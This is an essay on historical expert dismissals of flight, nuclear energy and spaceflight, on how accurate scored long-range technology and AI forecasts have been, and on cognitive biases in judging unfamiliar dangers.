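Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, argues that Rutherford's remark was perfectly reasonable in context, because he was discussing reactions that physicists produced with a beam of protons. A rough calculation supports this. A proton with half a million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles) could split a lithium nucleus and release about 17 million. But only around one proton in a hundred million did so, because nuclei repel protons and most protons miss. The reactions therefore released only about one three-millionth of the energy in the beam.

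Rutherford did not consider a self-sustaining reaction, although he knew about its main ingredient, the neutron, which his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, because neutrons have no charge. *Nature* reports that Rutherford was certain neutrons would become a powerful weapon of research. If one neutron could split an atom and release two more, the number of neutrons would double at each step without any beam. After about 80 doublings with no losses, there would be enough neutrons to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

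Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, thought of this while crossing a London street after reading about the speech. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, explained that H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, had prepared him for the idea. The book describes atomic power, atomic bombs and a world war in 1956 that destroys the major cities. Szilard read it in 1932 and was impressed, but did not regard it "as anything but fiction".

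Wells's novel gave Szilard a picture of the consequences of atomic weapons, but not the physics. Wells took the idea of atomic energy from the chemist Frederick Soddy's popular lectures on radium, and the bombs in the novel keep exploding for weeks, which no real weapon does. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean. In 1942, after the first chain reaction, he told Enrico Fermi that the day would go down as a black day in human history. In a recording kept by the American Institute of Physics, he again credited Wells for his awareness of the danger.

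Other physicists showed no enthusiasm. Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise £2,000 for experiments. The historian Alex Wellerstein later reexamined the patent on his blog Restricted Data and found that most of it describes a device that could not work, which complicates the story of Szilard as an ignored prophet. Szilard relied on particles made of two or four neutrons bound together, which nobody had shown to exist. One of his proposed reactions absorbs more energy than it releases. He had mentioned uranium and thorium in an early application, but dropped the passage from the final version.

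Szilard's favourite candidate was beryllium, which seemed unstable only because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to ignore the patent in 1934. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford himself had suggested double neutrons in 1920, so Szilard's assumption that they existed was less eccentric than it looks now. That is a fair defence of Szilard's competence, but it does not identify an element that would have worked. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* is too generous when it says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it, in December 1942, because the versions he had in mind in 1934 never worked.

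Szilard eventually agreed with the sceptics. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium, and Szilard cancelled his request in January. The discovery could have come much sooner, because Fermi had split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realizing it. When the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, almost nobody pursued the idea.

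Clarke classed Rutherford's remark as a failure of imagination, fairly, since fission was unknown in 1933. Scientists had discovered fission by early 1939, so the label no longer applied to doubts about a bomb. Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that a bomb might be possible, and Fermi's first reaction was "Nuts!" Fermi explained that there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

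Fermi may well have been right to put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, since nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but for Fermi this meant playing down the possibility and for Szilard it meant taking precautions. Writers who warn about AI now use the exchange. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it, adds that Fermi then reconsidered, and warns readers against one possible moral about remote possibilities. In Szilard's account, Fermi did not reconsider then, and the two continued to disagree. The argument advanced when Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium and, on 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon.

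Governments moved more slowly. Szilard drafted a letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, and President Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee met on 21 October and, as The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes, promised money for experiments at Columbia University, though only $6,000.

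Britain started later but reached a conclusion sooner, largely because of one short document. Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Frisch and Peierls (1940), wrote in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that the existing arguments "seemed to exclude" a uranium bomb. Those arguments concerned natural uranium, which is more than 99% uranium-238. Uranium-238 absorbs many neutrons without splitting, so physicists expected that a bomb would have to weigh many tons and would blow itself apart before releasing much energy. Frisch and Peierls considered separating out the other 0.7%, uranium-235. They calculated that less than a kilogram could explode, and they expected a force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite, enough to destroy the centre of a big city.

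The Frisch–Peierls memorandum of 1940 correctly concluded that an atomic bomb was possible, but its estimate of the smallest explosive mass was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms. The optimistic mistake helped to persuade people, and the true figure might have made the project look much less practical at the time.

The memorandum reached Henry Tizard, the government's adviser on air warfare, who asked George Thomson to form a committee. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that the two refugees could not join it, although Thomson consulted them. Thomson was among the physicists who had shown no interest in Szilard's idea a few years before, and Blackett also became a member. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb would work and could be ready by the end of 1943, and its report strongly influenced the American programme.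 The same experts who had dismissed a chain reaction when it had no known fuel therefore backed a bomb once a fuel was known, which looks more like a response to evidence than prejudice. The American committee also had less evidence to consider, since Einstein's letter described a bomb that might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

### The investigation of "Deadline"

The March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* carried Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline", in which an agent on another planet has to destroy a bomb made from separated uranium-235. The warring sides are the Sixa and the Seilla, "Axis" and "Allies" spelled backwards. The atomic bomb was then a secret project, so security officers suspected a leak and questioned both Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell.

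The investigators found no leak. Using their files, the historian Albert Berger showed in 1984 that Campbell had supplied the technical material from articles that scientists published before wartime secrecy began. Campbell also argued that if his magazine suddenly stopped mentioning atomic bombs, readers would guess why. Cartmill's bomb worked differently from the real one, but he published the central idea of separating uranium-235 17 months before Hiroshima.

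A science fiction story can therefore rest on sound physics, but the genre is not a reliable guide. In 1950 the same editor used the same magazine to launch Dianetics, L. Ron Hubbard's supposed science of the mind, and a reader who trusted him because of "Deadline" would have been badly misled. To judge whether "Deadline" was plausible, a reader had to check the published physics, as the investigators eventually did.

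### Spaceflight

Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, suggested in a paper for the Smithsonian that a rocket could carry flash powder to the Moon and that observers with telescopes would see it ignite. On 13 January 1920, a *New York Times* editorial objected that a rocket in space would have nothing to push against, and said that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

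This was an error about physics that Isaac Newton had settled in 1687. A rocket moves by throwing gas backwards. If a 1,000-kilogram rocket throws out one kilogram of gas at 2,000 metres a second, it gains about two metres a second in the other direction, with or without air around it. Goddard had tested this by firing small charges in a vacuum, and reported the results in the paper.

In 1920, The New York Times claimed that a rocket could not work in a vacuum. It published a correction on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. The long delay is weak evidence about expert opinion, because rocket engineers had never shared the mistake. Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and German V-2 rockets were reaching space by 1944.

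In 1936 Richard Woolley, a professional astronomer, reviewed a book on rockets for *Nature* and dismissed space travel as "essentially impracticable". He rejected the comparison with aircraft, which people had once dismissed in the same way. He had reason to think the task very hard. To escape the Earth, a rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second. With exhaust at 2.5 kilometres a second, a good figure for the fuels of the period, its launch mass must be *e*^(11.2/2.5), or about 88, times its final mass, before any allowance for air resistance. Nearly 99% of the launch mass would have to be fuel. Engineers later reached escape speed by using faster exhaust and dropping empty tanks on the way up.

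In January 1956 Woolley arrived in England to become Astronomer Royal and told reporters that talk of space travel was "utter bilge". The longer version in *Time* shows that his reasons had changed. He did not think anybody would ever put up enough money, and he thought that spending the same money on telescopes would teach people more about the universe.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite 21 months later, and the United States spent about $25 billion on reaching the Moon. Woolley had misjudged what governments would pay for, a subject on which an astronomer has no special knowledge. He made this mistake even though the US government had announced in July 1955 that it would launch a satellite. But his second point was about value. Two superpowers' willingness to pay for prestige does not refute it, and many astronomers would still choose the telescopes.

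### Errors of physics, engineering and timing

Clarke's two categories leave out some of these cases. Sorting them by what each person got wrong gives a different picture:

| Judgement | What was wrong | How long before events contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1901 | Engineering: better structures and engines did what he thought needed a new metal | 2 years |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Timing only | 2 years |
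| *New York Times*, 1903 | Engineering and timing | 69 days |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Physics that nobody had yet discovered | 5 years to fission, 9 to a chain reaction |
| *New York Times*, 1920 | Physics that scientists had long settled | False when printed |
| Woolley, 1956 | Politics and money | 21 months to a satellite, 13 years to the Moon |

Only a newspaper got settled physics wrong. The scientists mostly had their physics right but drew mistaken conclusions about other things, such as what engineers could build or what a government would buy. When an expert calls something impossible, it therefore helps to ask which law of nature it would break. Newcomb could not name a law that flying machines would break, and he knew that birds fly. Rutherford knew that atoms contain enormous energy, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared it would be released before people had learned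 to live in peace.

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and radioactive atoms showed that atoms could release energy. The human brain plays the same role in Chalmers's argument for AI. Such examples refute the claim of impossibility, but they do not show that people can build an artificial version soon or at a price anyone will pay. Wilbur Wright's forecast also suggests that working on a technology does not make its arrival date much easier to predict.

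### What a collection of mistakes can show

Popular lists of failed predictions are less reliable than these documents. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin as declaring in 1895 that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", but it gives no source, and nobody seems to have found one. In a genuine letter of December 1896, Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, which expresses strong doubt but does not claim impossibility. There is also no evidence for two other favourites: that Charles Duell, the head of the American patent office, said in 1899 that everything inventable had been invented, and that Thomas Watson of IBM saw a world market for about five computers.

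Even a list of genuine quotations is seriously biased, because people collect the dismissals that turned out to be wrong. If experts rejected a thousand proposals and were wrong about ten, a writer could fill a chapter with those ten, and the chapter would read the same if the experts had been wrong about five hundred. One well-documented case is enough to refute the rule that whatever experts dismiss must be false, but collecting more cases this way does not show how often experts are wrong.

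People with bad ideas can use these stories just as easily. *Historical Perspective* retells Newcomb's mistake about aircraft on a website about Bessler's wheel, an eighteenth-century machine that its inventor claimed would turn forever. Newcomb's mistake does not support that claim, because such a machine would violate the law of conservation of energy and aircraft do not.

In his 1901 article, Newcomb complained that people answered every objection with "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", and he was right that the inference is unsound. His example was a party that Congress had recently paid to bring down rain in Texas with explosives. Scientists who called the plan absurd were ridiculed, but the explosives did not bring rain. This correct dismissal appears on the same pages as Newcomb's mistaken dismissal of flight, but lists of expert errors include only the one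 about flight. To find out how often dismissals and bold forecasts are right, someone has to collect predictions without knowing how they turned out, and then score all of them.

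## How often bold forecasts came true

Several researchers have scored whole sets of forecasts in this way. One scored every innovation listed in a famous book, another scored every checkable statement in a group of official reports, and a third scored all the forecasts they could find by three well-known writers. These sets aren't random samples, because they include only published forecasts that survived.

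Even a forecast that contains a number can be hard to grade. In 1972 forecasters expected carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but it reached that level in about 2005. Read literally, the forecast was wrong. It would be correct under the rule in Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which accepts any date within 30% of the forecast's length. The forecast covered 28 years, so any year from 1992 to 2008 would count. The same rule can also fail forecasts for being too cautious. A 1970 forecast that a machine would be in use by 2000 would fail if people were using it by 1985.

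Wording causes just as much trouble. Under Mullins's rules, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, while a forecast that they would be commonplace did not. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), collected worse cases in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019). Forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

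He also found that forecasters had rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's forecasts right is a poor result for someone who claimed to be 90% sure of each, but a good one for someone who claimed 50%. No one had recorded what a simple guess would have predicted at the time, either, so a high score might only mean that the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts. The scores are still better evidence than anecdotes, as long as we read each one with its grading rule.

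### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. About 45% had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

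The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence. When Albright divided the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, and no other field had much more than half right. He attributed the difference to long, steady trends in the underlying technology. As computing became cheaper, more people could afford to try new ideas, and their work kept the trend going.

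The economist John Kay examined the direction of the errors in the same book. He noted that someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics. This may help explain Albright's result. His judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by 2000, so they counted early arrivals as successes. Forecasts about computers could therefore score well because the field moved faster than the forecasters expected.

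Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser rejected the charitable reading, that they meant something weaker, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. They rated these at even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given each of the hundred likelier innovations a chance above 83%, but fewer than half came true.

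### Official forecasts and their dates

Coefficient Giving also commissioned Mullins's study, which covers 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations and NASA. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts looking at least ten years ahead and was able to check 435 of them. Roughly a third succeeded under the 30% rule:

| Field | Checked | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
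| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Mullins calculated that a random guess at the date would succeed 21% of the time, and tested whether any forecasting method was clearly worse than guessing. None was, but this doesn't support Mullins's claim that every method did better than guessing. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time. That isn't strong evidence against experts, since all but one of these forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study. Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, at 49%, but they came from only three reports, and half of their successes came from one NASA document.

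According to Mullins, long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by the same group, found the same balance, and also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that eventually happened, which was the case for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The average error therefore leaves out technologies that never arrived, the most extreme cases of forecasts that were too early, and considerably understates how optimistic forecasters were.

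The RAND study's predictions that came true did so about six years sooner, on average, than the experts expected. Some had already come true when they were made. The experts predicted that soldiers would have light rocket weapons by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's team suspected that it had misunderstood what the experts meant in such cases.

Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study he had commissioned, but it does show how much the results depend on which forecasts are sampled. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 and found an overall accuracy of about 76%, twice Mullins's figure for technology. Armies fund the development of weapons they expect to need, so military forecasts can be partly self-fulfilling.

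### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked how well thoughtful people speculate about technology several decades ahead. He was then co-head of the same funder and believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. In 2022 he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction rather than the accuracy of their predictions. Arb used only their essays, non-fiction books and interviews.

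Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and graded each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). Most predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The graders also rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). The figures below cover predictions at least 30 years ahead, and the last column counts only those rated 4 or 5 for difficulty.

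| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, counting ambiguous as wrong | Difficult ones right, leaving out ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, people would study documents and read books on a telephone's screen, and ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got only one difficult prediction right out of 17, and his successes included the prediction that nobody would travel through time. In Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judged that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". He later recalled that he had often smirked at a claim and then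 realised it was true under a different name. Graders who did not stop to check would have marked such claims wrong.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, found far lower accuracy in 2022 when he graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most had made too few clear predictions to score. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had claimed that Kurzweil was right 86% of the time, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list Diamandis had cited and found four correct predictions out of 59.

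Part of the gap between Luu and Arb comes from the choice of people. The rest comes from the scoring rules, whose effect can be seen in another set of Kurzweil's predictions. Volunteers rated 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019, from 1 for true to 5 for false. Karnofsky relied on a summary in which 12% of all ratings were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found only three predictions, or 3%, whose average rounded to "true". His method is severe, because if four people rate a prediction true and a fifth rates it false, the average is 1.8, which rounds to 2, and the prediction doesn't count as true. But he was right that the 12% is a share of ratings, not of predictions, and that volunteers can distort it by choosing which questions to skip.

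Luu also objected to what Arb accepted as a prediction. One entry that Arb marked as right says only that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which no outcome could contradict. Luu also counted near misses as misses. That change alone lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, which is still several times Kurzweil's. Strict grading therefore lowers every score but does not explain all of the difference.

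Luu blamed the futurists' failures on shallow knowledge of their subjects and a habit of extending every curve upwards. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year each year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year each year. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. This does not necessarily contradict Mullins's finding that trend forecasts did best, because many of those forecasts extended official population counts or published spacecraft data, while Kurzweil overstated the trend before he extended it.

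For contrast, Luu graded two people he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 bets that had come due, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. That method would miss a dramatic event, so his perfect score doesn't help anyone predict when one will happen.

### Forecasts that ran far ahead

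Sceptics of AI also have strong examples. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. That hadn't happened by 1985, and it still hasn't in 2026. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell had said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did eventually beat the reigning champion in a match, but it took until 1997, about four times as long as they had predicted.

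Nuclear power worked, but it still fell short of forecasts. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the commission expected about a thousand American reactors by 2000, but there were only 104. The generation after Rutherford, who had been too pessimistic about the physics, underestimated the cost. Engineers could also build flying cars, but few people had a use for one that justified the price, noise and danger.

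In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That is soon enough to be exciting, but the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of other people, and many writers repeated this result. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The finding that predictions cluster at 15 to 25 years still stands, and it is a good reason to discount any single person's date for human-level AI.

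### Scored forecasts of AI since 2022

Recent forecasts avoid many of the old problems because organisers write precise questions and ask for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease. Others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, mostly on world events. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well overall.

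Both groups underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered AI's results in competition mathematics, academic knowledge, reading long texts and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, figures Longterm Wiki also reports. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by 2025 and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard that July.

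One unlikely event proves little, since things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Four in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, although they are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting hydrogen from renewable power to be cheaper, and more machines to be removing carbon dioxide from the air, than turned out to be the case. The institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts, and wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress.

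The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports that people who forecast the near future well did not have distinctive views about human extinction. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose estimate of the long-term danger to trust.

The scenario *AI 2027* made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025, and it describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, they had expected AI agents to solve 85% of the problems in a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best systems that August solved about 75%. If everything ran at 65% of the forecast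 speed, the superhuman programmer that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive about a year late, in early 2028.

The forecasters judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on track, but outsiders tend to rate such claims lower. Luu describes a futurist who gave himself five out of ten, while most readers gave him zero or one. But few forecasters publish an unfavourable number about their own work within a year, and this number makes the scenario's later dates easier to judge.

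Forecasters increasingly state their predictions in terms of METR's "time horizon". METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a system's success rate changes with the time people need. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, so a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

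Anyone who extended that long-run trend from early 2025 would have been too cautious within a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Doublings every seven months would have given 3.3 hours a year later, but METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. Even doublings every four months would have given only eight hours. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while later estimates by others are nearer four months.

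METR's measure is unreliable at the top of its range. To find where the curve passes 50%, METR needs tasks that a system often gets wrong, but its collection has few that take people more than a day or two. Once a system solves most of those, one or two extra successes can move the estimate by many hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 it reported only "at least 16 hours". A forecast that the horizon would reach, say, 40 hours by the end of 2026 may therefore be impossible to score. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic checks of the results, and most jobs require a success rate well above 50%.

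### Which way the errors run

Forecasts about physical technology have mostly been too bold. Hibernation, undersea colonies, cheap nuclear electricity and flying cars all came late or not at all, often because of cost or lack of demand rather than physics. Forecasters were right more often about computers and communication, and when they were wrong, they tended to predict too little.

Forecasts of AI do not fit neatly into either group. For half a century, starting with Simon, people who predicted human-level machines expected them too soon, while those who forecast AI's test results in 2022 expected progress to be slower than it was. Both errors were possible because Simon predicted machines that could do any work, and the tournament covered only particular exams. A person today could easily underestimate next year's test scores and overestimate how soon AI will run a hospital or a building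 site, where progress depends on overcoming the physical and commercial obstacles that made so many earlier forecasts wrong.

Who makes the forecast also matters. Public futurists such as Kurzweil, whose reputations rest on a vision of rapid change, have been much too early. Superforecasters, who are good at noticing that most things stay the same, were the most surprised by AI's progress on tests. AI experts came closer but still expected too little progress. *AI 2027* predicted very fast progress and overshot moderately, though it had the advantage of being written three years later. Each group has so few scored forecasts of AI that the order could change within a year or two.

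## What experiments show about judging unfamiliar dangers

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal in mathematics had excellent records, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their mistake. Writers who warn about AI often suggest instead that people rely on habits of judgement that work well in daily life but fail when something new comes along. Psychologists have tested several of these habits, mostly with questions about floods, loans and epidemics. Their results are useful here only if they hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments, and many well-known findings in psychology have not. They must also apply to AI, which few experiments have checked.

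### Absurd claims

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim false because it is unlike anything familiar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, described it in 2007. He accepted that the habit is usually reliable, and listed three circumstances in which it misleads people. Scott Alexander quotes the list in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*:

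- A person knows the law behind a familiar pattern, and the law predicts an exception. Most things fall, but anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should expect it to rise.
- Good statistical evidence contradicts a familiar rule, and people reject the evidence because the rule seems obvious.
- The familiar pattern does not last over the period in question. Yudkowsky thought that daily life changes so much in fifty years that an accurate description of the future usually sounds absurd.

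One of his examples is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom American prosecutors charged with fraud in 1913 over what they called an "absurd and deliberately misleading" promise that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers did it in 1915. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his business associates, so investors who dismissed the promise were right to avoid the shares even though the prediction came true.

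Yudkowsky suggested that the habit might be the reverse of a better-studied one called representativeness, which is judging how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical case. In an experiment Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973, students read a sketch of Tom W., a tidy, unsociable graduate student with a taste for corny puns. One group ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them, and another ranked them by how much he resembled a typical student in each. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Participants ignored how many students each field had, although they knew that the fields that suited Tom W. were small. Later researchers have replicated most of Kahneman and Tversky's early problems of this kind.

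Much less evidence supports extending the Tom W. result to superintelligence. Kahneman and Tversky showed that resemblance makes people too confident that a person belongs to a group. They did not test whether a lack of resemblance makes people reject forecasts about technology, and nobody else seems to have either.

Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that over the past few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to dismiss absurd-sounding forecasts. One objection is that most absurd claims are false and the famous exceptions are a selected sample. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding claim a 1 in 1,000 chance loses 6.9 points for each one that comes true and almost nothing for each false one. Someone who says "I don't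 know" by always answering 50% loses 0.69 points every time. The dismissive person therefore does worse only if more than about one absurd claim in ten comes true. Nobody has counted, but the true share is probably much lower, given how many perpetual-motion machines, miracle cures and dates for the end of the world have been proposed.

Dismissing absurd-sounding claims can still be dangerous when the stakes are high. If one such claim in fifty comes true, a person who gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance will score well for accuracy on average but underestimate the risk twentyfold.

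Alexander argues that nobody can do without judgements of absurdity, because every argument leaves some possibility unchecked that seems too silly to investigate. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as long as Ireland, and a reader objected that he had given no real argument. Alexander answered that even if he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that Saudi builders cannot work ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he checked that too, he would be assuming that they have no secret technology.

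Alexander offers what he calls parts of a mediocre answer. People can record their predictions to find out how often things they call impossible happen, listen when someone they trust brings facts, and occasionally check a belief they feel sure of. They can also ask why anyone is making the claim. For the Saudi plan, he could point to a powerful ruler whose subjects were afraid to contradict him. With AI, company directors might profit from exaggerating what their products will do, but that does not explain why academics with nothing to sell make the same claims.

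### Floods and remembered examples

People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman called availability. In their best-known demonstration, most participants wrongly thought that letters such as R are more common at the start of English words than in third place, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. But the experiment used only five letters, all of which are more common in third place, unlike most consonants. When Peter Sedlmeier and two colleagues tested a wider range of letters in 1998, availability did not predict people's answers.

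Judgements about causes of death are better evidence. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes a 1978 study whose participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, people's errors correlated strongly with how often two newspapers reported each kind of death (0.85 for one newspaper and 0.89 for the other). This doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

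People show the habit even when real money is at stake, as with flood insurance. Many people on flood plains refuse insurance even when government subsidies make it cost far less than the expected damage. The geographer Robert Kates wrote in 1962 that such people are "very much prisoners of their experience". The economist Justin Gallagher later compared American insurance records with a history of large floods. He found that the number of policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood and then gradually fell back to its earlier level, although the danger had not changed.

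Some of those buyers had no choice, because Americans who accept certain kinds of federal disaster aid must insure their homes. Gallagher's most useful comparison avoids this problem by looking at places that stayed dry but received the same television stations as a flooded area. The number of policies there rose by a third as much as in the flooded area, although residents had suffered no damage and had only seen the flood on the news.

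Yudkowsky inferred that people tend to treat the worst event they remember as an upper limit, and will therefore underestimate the risk of extinction, which no living person can have witnessed. The inference is reasonable, but availability does not clearly predict what people will think about AI, because almost everyone can picture a machine taking over the world from films, even though nobody remembers it happening. The flood studies do not show whether a fictional example affects judgment the way a remembered one does.

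### Psychological distance

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think more abstractly about things that feel remote in time, place or social closeness, or that seem unlikely. They call this remoteness psychological distance, and their theory is known as construal-level theory. *Climate Change From a Distance* applies the theory to global warming. It seems to fit superintelligence even better, since superintelligence is both in the future and uncertain. If the theory is right, people may agree in general that AI could be dangerous without ever thinking concretely about what to do.

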